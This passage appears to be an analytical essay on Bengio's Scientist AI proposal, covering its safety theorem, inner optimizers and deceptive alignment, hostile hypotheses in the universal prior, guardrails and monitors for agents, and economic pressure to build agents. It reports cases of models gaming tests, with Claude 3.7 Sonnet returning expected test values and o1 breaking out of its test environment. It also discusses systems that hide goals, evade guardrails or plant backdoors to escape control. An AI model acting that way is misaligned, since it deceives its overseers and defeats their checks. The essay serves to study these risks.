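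A claim is evidence for a fact only if the source is more likely to make the claim when the fact is true than when it is false. The Flat Earth Society would publish its claim that the Earth is flat in either case, so the claim gives the Predictor almost no evidence about the Earth's shape. If a weather station reports rain on 95% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones, a report of rain multiplies the odds of rain by 19.

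Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on it would learn to repeat the sentence. A Predictor trained on contextualized data would instead learn more from each copy about the people who write such things. This works only if the Predictor treats the copies as dependent on one another, since a million independent and reliable witnesses would be strong evidence that the Earth is flat.

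Contextualization treats goals the same way. If a robot in a novel promises to stop anyone from switching it off, the record describes the novel's content. The Predictor can learn about novels from this record, but training never requires it to continue in the robot's voice.

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, written before the 2026 paper, objects that anyone who trains on human data is "back at pre-training an AI which can play a potentially malicious character". This is correct about the system's abilities, because a Predictor that explains human text well must be able to model malicious people, and a user could recover next-word predictions from it through a series of true-or-false questions. But a language model writes as some character or author whenever a program samples text from it, while Scientist AI would do so only if a user or scaffold asked what someone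 would write. The rule against public questions about how agents behave therefore also helps keep simulated agents out of the answers.

The rewriting program could fail. If it mislabeled one claim in 10,000 as an established fact and processed a billion claims, it would add 100,000 mislabeled, unverified claims to the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest quality checks for suspicious records, and acknowledge that someone might attack the program.

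### Does factual phrasing keep its meaning?

Mathematics and physics provide many records in factual form, but politics, history and psychology provide very few. The Predictor might therefore learn the wrong meaning for factual questions in those fields. If asked about a minister's motives, for instance, it could answer with what well-informed people would say about them. It would then be imitating people again, and users could hardly notice.

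Bengio and colleagues reply that training covers the factual form even where no measurement exists, because the Explainer has to generate the question of whether each claim is true. They also expect the intended meaning to give the simplest account of the data. If the minister took a bribe, that one fact can explain a newspaper report, a bank transfer, an angry denial and a resignation. A Predictor that gave another meaning to "the minister took a bribe" would need a separate explanation for several of these records. The claim and the possible fact also use the same words, which should help the Predictor generalize their meaning from fields with many measurements to fields with few.

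One test that Bengio and colleagues propose uses pairs of questions that differ only in form. "The compound is toxic" and "The manufacturer stated that the compound is toxic" should receive different probabilities if the manufacturer has a reason to lie.

The reply is convincing when sources disagree or when several kinds of evidence bear on a question, but weaker for mistakes that almost everyone shares. For much of the 20th century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, but bacteria turned out to cause many of them. A Predictor trained on the older medical literature could explain that literature equally well by assuming that stress causes ulcers or by assuming only that doctors believed it does. To tell the two explanations apart, the Predictor needs observations that would differ if the doctors were wrong. Without them it should report uncertainty, but nobody has shown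 that a trained Predictor would do so.

### Goals that training might produce

Even with perfect contextualization, training could give the Predictor a goal of its own. The early critics only hinted at this danger. Yudkowsky remarked in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a question-answering machine would need goals, and Gwern warned in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a tool's built-in planners might discover dangerous drives. Neither explained why training for accuracy would produce something goal-directed.

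Christiano described a more exact mechanism in 2016, in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* He considered Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that no real computer could carry out. The method starts with every computer program that might have generated the data. It gives a program ℓ bits long a starting weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that don't fit the data.

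Some short programs describe entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those universes. These beings could work out that a predictor elsewhere uses their universe as a hypothesis. They could then make their universe's output match the predictor's data for a long time, and make the output false when an important decision depends on the next forecast.

Testing such a hypothesis against past data doesn't rule it out, because the beings make sure that it fits. Its weight depends on its length, and shorter programs get more weight. If an honest program takes 300 bits and the hostile one takes 290, the hostile program has 1,024 times as much weight. If the hostile program takes 320 bits, it has about a millionth of the honest program's weight. Christiano argued that hostile programs might well have the advantage. The argument doesn't transfer directly to neural networks,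 because none could simulate whole universes in this way, but it does show that a method with no goal can still output forecasts that an agent has chosen.

In 2019, Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and three other researchers described how ordinary training might produce an agent, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training selects networks by their results, so a network that searches for ways to reach its own goal can be selected as long as that goal leads to the right outputs in training. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer.

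Their most worrying case was "deceptive alignment". A system might perform well in training only to keep developers from changing its goal, then pursue that goal once training ends. To do this, the system needs a goal that extends beyond the current training step, some representation of the training process, and an expectation that training will end.

Critics of this scenario point out that an early, clumsy schemer would make errors that training corrects, as in the bank forecasts. In *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) make a related case against several accounts of a subroutine taking over an advanced imitator. Bengio and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which recent models could detect that people were testing them, and possibly that they were in training. These results make one ingredient of deceptive alignment more realistic,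 but they don't show that a pure predictor would acquire the others.

### The safety theorem

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that Scientist AI is safe at the start and end of training. A network with random parameters has no persistent goal, because pursuing one in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices. The ideal posterior at the end of training has no goal either. A real Predictor will always be somewhere between these two states, and the 2026 theorem bounds the chance that it is dangerous at any step.

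Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. They sort all possible Predictors into "loss bands", so that the Predictors in a band have nearly the same training error. The theorem uses two quantities:

- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the parameters are random.
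- *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

In the proof, the dangerous fraction within any band starts at *R*_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most *C*_bad, so it never exceeds *C*_bad × *R*_shell. Training also moves Predictors from high-error bands to low-error bands, but the overall chance of a dangerous Predictor stays within the same limit because it is an average over the bands.

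If *R*_shell is one in a million and *C*_bad is 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. But if networks with a powerful internal search procedure learn faster, and dangerous Predictors usually contain such a procedure, training might favour these networks until half of the Predictors in some band are dangerous. For the same *R*_shell, *C*_bad would then have to be at least 500,000, so the theorem could not guarantee a chance below one half. If *C*_bad were a million, the bound would be 100% and would rule out nothing.

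The developers in this example rewarded accuracy, not danger, but rewarding accuracy favoured a property that dangerous Predictors happened to share. Consequence invariance removes the direct reward for harmful effects, but it can't by itself rule out this kind of accident.

The parts of the safety argument have very different support:

| Part of the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from the definitions of *C*_bad and *R*_shell | Proved |
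| A finite *C*_bad exists, the condition called "no large enrichment" | Assumed |
| *C*_bad is small | Argued from consequence invariance |
| *R*_shell is small | Argued from the number of coordinated errors that serious harm requires |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, or left for designers to check in each deployment |
| The prior and the data are neutral | Assumed |

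The formal condition is weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only some finite number, however large. The practical guarantee therefore depends on the arguments that *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* goes further than the theorem, stating that the training "does not produce a schemer".

For readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. As computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its risk approaches the posterior's risk. It does not depend on *C*_bad, but it holds only in the limit. Developers who stop training at a finite point could not tell from this result whether their Predictor was dangerous.

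### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument that *R*_shell is small depends on how many errors a harmful plan would need. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

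Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the rarity argument depends heavily on how close the errors are to independent. A network's judgments rely on shared internal features, so one faulty feature, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in a million had that feature, the dangerous fraction would be about 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

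An inner optimizer would be an especially compact source of coordinated errors. A network with a goal and a search procedure could work out which false estimate serves its goal in each new case, so it would not need to store the estimates. The number of errors in a harmful plan is therefore weak evidence of how rare such networks are, unless someone also shows that goals and search procedures are rare among networks with low training error.

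The paper's appendix allows for some of this. It gives a sharper bound for a single loss band, which has the form

P(dangerous, within the band) ≤ exp(*A* − *S*).

*S* measures how sparse dangerous Predictors are in the band. *A* combines corrections for the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm, any bias in the random starting parameters, and how well the training signals happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. With *A* = 100 and *S* = 1,000, the bound is e⁻⁹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹¹. If *A* stays at 100 but *S* is only 90, the bound is greater than 1, so it is useless.

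Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that *S* can collapse if the harmful errors barely affect the training error. They therefore require training to give real weight to questions about harm. If such questions made up only a millionth of the training objective, a Predictor could get all of them wrong with almost no increase in its training error.

Researchers could test parts of this argument by searching for dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small. Failing to find any would prove much less, because random networks almost never have errors as low as a trained network's, so nobody could draw a representative sample of the starting distribution in the bands that matter most. Researchers could also check whether the signals available to training, such as the size of its corrections, predict which networks are dangerous.

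### When the posterior itself is misleading

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates of harm. Christiano's hostile hypotheses are awkward for this approach because Scientist AI's prior assigns probabilities to programs and may favour short ones, much as Solomonoff induction does.

Suppose a hostile program has 90% of the posterior weight and forecasts no harm from some answer. Ordinary causal models have the other 10% and forecast a 30% chance of harm. The posterior's estimate is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would report 3% and have no training error, and the underestimate would not count as a deviation under the theorem.

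Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. People could find such a model by asking the system how it explains the data. A posterior that represented a malicious agent would also predict the harm the agent does, so the guardrail would become more cautious.

This is a good answer when the agent is a person or an AI in our world. It is less convincing for Christiano's case, in which the hostile beings choose the forecasts, including the forecast of harm. Bengio and colleagues also require future events to follow causal mechanisms that operated in the past, which may help because a hypothesis then can't switch to a new rule on a certain date. But a mechanism that had always responded to how important a question was could still satisfy this requirement, even if no sufficiently important question had come up before.

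As of early December 2026, no detailed independent critique of the theorem seems to have appeared. *AI Safety*, from September, supports the design but presents it as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Knowledge that a model cannot put into words

Hidden goals would be easier to find if people could read everything a model represents. A 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu calls the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". In the report's example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and the predictor may represent a theft that the camera will not show. People train the predictor to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" on cases they can check.

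The model could report what it represents about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would answer. Both would do equally well in this training, because they differ only when the camera footage is misleading, and in those cases people can't supply the correct answer. The same difficulty arises with the ulcers, where a Predictor could learn either the truth or what doctors would say.

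Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. A user can ask about the diamond in factual form, and an auditor can read the hypotheses that the Explainer is trained to produce in support of the answer.

This leaves knowledge that the model can't express as statements. For example, a network might respond to a pattern in the shapes of molecules that often accompanies toxicity but has no name in any language. The Explainer could not mention the pattern, so an auditor who read the explanation would not learn of it. Bengio and colleagues accept that such representations may exist, and that an inner optimizer could in principle produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

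In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Withheld knowledge is mostly an inconvenience for a scientist who wants an answer, but it can be dangerous in a guardrail. If an unnamed pattern in the network points to a 30% risk of poisoning, but the estimate the network can express is 2%, the guardrail may release the recipe.

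Bengio and colleagues maintain that their safety result does not require a full solution. To cause serious harm, a hidden optimizer would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and the theorem covers that pattern whatever its cause. Protection against goals that nobody can read in the explanations therefore depends on *C*_bad and *R*_shell being small, which they have argued but not proved.

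## Will predictors be turned into agents because agents are more useful?

A predictor with no goals can become part of an agent if someone writes a program that queries it for the action most likely to work and then carries that action out. The economic argument against tool AI is that people will do this because a system that acts saves them time and work. A proof that Scientist AI never develops goals of its own would not answer this argument, because people could still build an agent around it.

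Yudkowsky gave part of the argument in 2012, when he replied to Karnofsky that most software acts without asking a person first. A factory robot, for instance, doesn't suggest movements for a worker to make. He thought people overlook this because they mainly notice programs that communicate with them. In his view, asking a person is usually more trouble than the advice is worth. Programs that did ask, such as theorem provers that follow a route proposed by a mathematician, did so mainly where computers could not yet do part of the job. If he was right, people should lose these roles as AI improves.

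### The review bottleneck

Gwern made the cost of asking more exact in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when only one part of it becomes faster. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the total time and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose an AI takes 10 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes 10 minutes to check it, so *h* = 0.5. As the AI gets faster, the times change as follows:

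| AI's time | Total with review | Speed-up since the start | Total without review | Gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1.8 | 1 minute | 11 times faster |
| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 1.98 | 6 seconds | 101 times faster |

The check takes 10 minutes however fast the AI becomes, so the total speed can at most double. The gain from removing the reviewer keeps growing as the AI gets faster. Gwern adds that a firm might then replace the reviewer with an AI, even one that is worse in many other respects.

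Whether removing the reviewer is profitable depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose the one-minute AI is right 90% of the time alone and 99% of the time with a reviewer. In an eight-hour day, it makes about 44 decisions with review, and on average fewer than one is wrong. Without review, it makes 480 decisions, and about 48 are wrong. If each right decision earns one dollar, removing the reviewer is profitable only if each wrong one costs less than about eight dollars. A firm that sorts customer emails might accept a 10% error rate, but a hospital that sets drug doses should not.

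The calculation also concerns the delay for a single decision. A firm that wants more decisions can hire ten reviewers and pay ten wages. It can also have a person check only one decision in ten. With the one-minute AI, this cuts the average time per decision from 11 minutes to 2, but the firm needs a good way to pick which decisions to check.

Neither remedy works in high-frequency trading, Gwern's main example, because a trade that arrives late is worthless. He was not surprised that Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012 through faulty software. A profitable firm of this kind can't have many people in the process, so its staff have trouble finding and stopping a fault before the losses mount.

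Gwern also describes the history of "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the game to several programs but still won games by choosing among their suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings for the programs. This is good evidence that a person who once improved a program's results by reviewing its choices can later make them worse, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

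Gwern's example from aviation is less convincing. Human error now causes most airline accidents, and he doubts that pilots who oversee an autopilot make flying safer on balance. But accident figures leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the spread of agents. He expects the pressure to build them to remain, because people who ask for a route want to be at their destination without driving.

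### Karnofsky's expectation

Karnofsky thought that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because nearly all the software he knew could display its results and leave the decision to the user. This was a good forecast of how general AI systems would begin, since GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 produced text and people decided what to do with it. K. Eric Drexler later supported Karnofsky's view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that AI tools for narrow tasks would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

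The Tool AI proposal was a poorer forecast of what companies do with a tool once they have it. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests versions of Google Maps on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. If so, Google selects the outputs partly for their effects, even though Maps only displays routes.

YouTube is a better-documented case. In a 2019 talk that Gwern cites in a later addition to his essay, a researcher described replacing a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. The new system accounted for the later effects of each recommendation and could "lead the users toward a different state". It produced YouTube's largest single-launch improvement in two years. The program became more of an agent without gaining any new way to act, since it still only suggests videos.

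### From GPT-3 to agent products

Programmers began connecting GPT-3 to the command line within months of its release. *gptsh*, which appeared in December 2020, translates requests in ordinary language into shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. It is meant to help people with commands they haven't memorized.

Two years later, *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (2022), on george.mand.is, described a program that left out the human check. The user asks a question about the computer, and the model writes a script to find the relevant information. The program runs whatever script comes back and gives the output to the model, which writes the answer. The developer called the program "ill-advised" and told readers not to use it.

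In 2011 Karnofsky argued that sensible people would not connect a tool to an acting program until they were very confident it was safe. The developer of this toy was well aware of the danger and connected them anyway. But the risk was mostly to one person's computer, so the episode doesn't show that a laboratory would be as casual with a far more powerful system.

AutoGPT followed in 2023. As TheZvi explained in *On AutoGPT*, it has GPT-4 list tasks, rank them and carry them out, with access to the internet and a separate memory for its progress. This is very close to the "master" program that Tallinn imagined in 2011, which repeatedly queries a predictor for the next step and takes it. AutoGPT quickly became the top project on GitHub. Tallinn had also doubted that people would refrain from using a tool to build another kind of AI, and a venture capitalist did this by having GPT-4 write the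 code for a similar program that turns GPT-4 into an agent.

By 2025 the largest AI companies were promoting agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, If Anyone Builds It, collects their announcements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Microsoft announced an age of AI agents, and xAI used similar language for its Grok 3 model. Google presented a research prototype that a user could show a task once and that would then do similar tasks on its own.

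Bengio, the leading advocate of a non-acting design, shares Gwern's view of the market. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he said that companies could "make the fast buck" with agents and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible", as Goldman reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026).

These agents were still poor at most paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

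An agent in this test works through a whole project, and people judge only the finished result. This falls between the positions of 2012 and 2016. Nobody approves the individual steps, whereas Karnofsky's user would. But a client still has to review the work, because even the best agent fails on more than half of the projects. The index doesn't measure how much paid work firms give to agents or how often their staff check it, but the two results suggest that the agents' incompetence is becoming a weaker reason to keep a person involved.

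### Demand from people or a tendency of the system?

Gwern's economic argument does not depend on AIs tending to become agents on their own, though the word "want" in his title can suggest this. Someone had to write the program that connected GPT-3 to a command line, and without that program GPT-3 would have gone on producing text.

*If Anyone Builds It* makes two separate claims: that companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them, and that systems "tend to get more driven" as training makes them more effective. Its evidence for the second claim includes two cases of behaviour that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the values that the tests expected.

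Both models had been trained for results, so the examples don't show that a pure predictor would behave the same way. Developers chose that training partly because it makes a more useful product. Commercial pressure can therefore turn a predictor into an agent in two ways. A programmer can put a scaffold around it without changing its probabilities, as with the GPT-3 toy. A company can also train the model itself for results, as YouTube did with its recommendations.

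The difference is crucial for Scientist AI because a scaffold is compatible with consequence invariance, while rewarding the Predictor for the results of its answers violates it. LawZero can plan for users who want agents, but its safety argument no longer applies if a company uses reinforcement learning on the Predictor to improve sales.

### A guardrail for other companies' agents

One way around the economic argument is to sell the predictor to agent developers. Bengio's first planned use for Scientist AI is as a guardrail for their agents, so the Predictor doesn't have to do an agent's job better than the agent does. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk by Bengio published in April 2025, already proposed using non-agentic systems to monitor agents.

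A guardrail also changes the review calculation, because the reviewer is now a machine. If an agent takes one second per action and the guardrail takes 0.2 seconds to check it, the work takes only 20% longer. But *AI Safety* also allows for sending decisions to a person, which could bring the bottleneck back. If one action in 100 goes to someone who needs 10 minutes to review it, 100 actions take 2 minutes of computing and 10 minutes of human review. The guardrail would have to refer fewer than one action in 500 for human review to take less than half of the total time.

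Companies already use monitors, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that each common kind has a weakness. A small network that specializes in detecting harm may miss what a more intelligent agent is doing. A full-sized language model may be intelligent enough but have hidden goals, and he compared it to a prison guard who might be corrupt. In the same interview, Wiblin said that Anthropic had its Mythos model monitor Mythos because other models did the job less well. He thought a less intelligent monitor could still be valuable if its developers built it very differently, because it would be less likely to support the agent's schemes.

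The strategy requires companies to pay for the guardrail and accept that it will block some tasks. Wiblin estimated that a Predictor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio agreed, though he expected a guardrail to need less computing because it specializes in assessing harm. A rival without a guardrail would still save money and finish the blocked tasks. Bengio expects the first buyers to come from fields where a mistake is very damaging, such as banking or the military, and thinks reliability will matter more to other customers as agents spread. A working guardrail might also speed up that spread, because it would make untrusted agents easier to sell.

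### Laws, treaties and a period of safety research

Governments could change the incentives by restricting agents. Bengio supports restrictions but doesn't propose a ban. The simplest treaty he described in April 2026 would have countries promise to develop advanced AI only with methods that offer strong assurances of safety, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. He would start with a coalition of democratic countries and eventually include the rest of the world. The coalition could also pay for a full-scale Scientist AI, which a company in a close race may not risk building.

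Bengio regards the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company or country does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, although all would be safer if none did. A treaty helps only if its members can check one another's compliance, and Bengio said too few people were working on how countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, could do this. Wiblin raised the worry that 10 or 20 governments with very powerful AI could oppress the rest of the world or their own citizens. Bengio replied that a coalition with clear commitments would be harder to corrupt than a single government.

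Events since 2020 suggest another difficulty for any law against agents. A short program that anyone could write turned the GPT-3 toy into an agent, and the model inside it was the same one other people used to draft emails. Rules about how companies train models would not cover this program, and extending them to what programs do with a model's output would make them apply to millions of users.

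Bengio argues that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear falling behind, and that a safe alternative would make strict rules easier to pass because companies could meet them and still sell capable systems. On this view, the technical work and the law depend on each other, since governments have little reason to require a design that nobody has built, and without pressure companies have little reason to adopt it.

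Other people would use predictors mainly to solve the safety problem before agents become too powerful. Karnofsky suggested this in 2012, when he wrote that a tool might help so much with the theory of friendliness that earlier work on it would no longer matter. Hubinger and colleagues proposed conditioning predictive models for the same purpose, though they expected this to work only up to some level of capability. Janus and others wanted researchers to work closely with models trained only to predict text. This plan could work even if agents eventually win in the market, but only if predictors produce useful research while they are still competitive and the people who build agents apply the results.

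The second condition is the harder one. Safety research competes with research that makes agents more capable, and companies use AI for both. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers boasted that they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. Bengio most urgently asks companies to stop using untrusted systems to design their successors. He fears that such a system could hide a backdoor in the code to help later versions escape human control. If companies ignore this request, there will be less time for a predictor's help to make a difference.

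### An agent made from an honest predictor

According to Wiblin, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently was that people want agents and it isn't one. In April 2026, Bengio responded by proposing to build an agent from it. He said a user could ask the honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program can get a policy from the predictor by asking this about many actions and picking one.

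In symbols, the program looks for the action *a* that maximizes

*Q*(*G* and *S* | *c*, do(*a*)),

where *G* means that the user's goal is achieved, *S* means that the safety goal is achieved, and *c* is the context. This is very close to Karnofsky's pseudocode of 2011 with "report" replaced by "execute":

| Step | Karnofsky's tool | Bengio's agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Find candidates** | Go through all possible actions | Consider the actions that a scaffold or a trained policy proposes |
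| **Predict** | Predict the outcome of each action | Estimate the chance that each action meets the user's goal and the safety goal |
| **Choose** | Keep the action that scores best by the user's rule | Keep the best action that passes the guardrail |
| **Finish** | Report the action to a person | Carry out the action |

The safety goal alone would not be enough. Suppose a hospital's new schedule has a 60% chance of shortening waiting times and a 99% chance of being safe, while giving an AI control of all bookings has a 90% chance of shortening them and an 80% chance of being safe. If these chances are independent, the schedule has about a 59% chance of both working and being safe, and AI control has a 72% chance. The program would choose AI control and accept a 20% chance of harm, because the higher chance of working outweighs the added risk. A guardrail that rejects any plan with more than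 a 2% chance of harm would leave only the schedule.

Wiblin told Bengio that critics had once objected to the plan because anyone could turn the oracle into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal. He asked whether Bengio now meant to do this himself while preserving some of the safety, and Bengio said yes. Bengio thus conceded that people will want agents and that a predictor is easy to convert into one. He disputed only that the resulting agent must be dangerous. He also gave up the protection Karnofsky cared about most, having a person consider each plan before anyone carries it out. In Bengio's agent, people set the goals and the limits on risk, and the program decides the rest.

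The idea was not a complete reversal, because Bengio had already said in his April 2025 talk that non-agentic AI could be a first step towards safe agents. He told Wiblin that his presentations had focused too much on the predictor.

### Can people inspect the agency?

Bengio and colleagues place any agency in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code". If that code is a short program that queries the Predictor, ranks the answers and applies a limit, it improves on a network trained by reinforcement learning. An auditor can read the goal and the limit, and an engineer can change them without retraining.

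But in the interview, Bengio described a more ambitious design, in which the agent's policy and its guardrail would be the same neural network answering different kinds of questions, and developers would train both together. If a network learns which actions to propose, part of the agency is in its parameters, where nobody can read it as code. The claim that people can inspect the agency is therefore much stronger for a simple scaffold than for the agent Bengio hopes to build.

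Bengio argued for training the policy and the guardrail together because a policy that is trained separately and learns how the guardrail responds may find actions that the guardrail wrongly passes, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's rules. He called a completely adversarial contest of this kind "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. A developer who controls both parts can train the policy to avoid actions whose risk the guardrail can't estimate well.

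The Predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers are. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, with an uncertainty range of 0.1% to 8%. A system with a 2% limit could reject the action because the top of that range is above the limit. This doesn't help with mistakes the system makes confidently.

Bengio said in April that the same kind of mathematics would give guarantees for the agent. The safety theorem he and his colleagues published that summer covers only the Predictor behind its guardrail. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work. *AI Safety*, published in September, describes a scaffold that plans and a Predictor that checks its actions, but offers no proof that the combination is safe.

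The gap matters because an agent searches through many possible actions. Suppose the Predictor badly underestimates the harm of one action in 10,000, with no pattern to its errors. Someone who asks about 100 actions has about a 1% chance of encountering such an error. A scaffold that examines 100,000 actions will encounter about ten, and it may choose one of them because harmful actions that look safe can score very well. The theorem's argument relies on Predictors rarely having errors that fit together into a harmful plan. But a scaffold can assemble such a plan from scattered errors, even if the Predictor has no hidden goal.

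### Could the design arrive in time?

Wiblin reports that critics doubt Scientist AI would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They also argue that leading systems are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that it may come too late to matter. The sums involved support the second criticism. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio thought this would pay for a demonstration, but that a full-scale model would cost billions. He said a guardrail made from an existing model could come fairly soon, while the agent might take "more years than months".

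Wiblin also explained why many safety researchers prefer to improve current systems. If the chance of disaster is 50% and fixing the worst practices would cut it to 10%, that work removes 40 percentage points of risk. A perfect new design could then remove only the remaining 10, and if it had a one-in-five chance of arriving in time, its expected benefit would be 2 points. Bengio answered that both efforts can be pursued at once, that his project would cost a fraction of what companies already spend, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. These are good reasons to fund the work, but they don't show that it would be finished in time.

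To meet the deadline, Bengio plans to release weaker versions first. LawZero can continue training an existing model with the new objective and contextualized data, which costs far less than starting again. But the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, so it doesn't cover the version most likely to be ready in time. Bengio thinks that version would probably be safe enough to use as a guardrail, and hopes it would give researchers time to build the rest.
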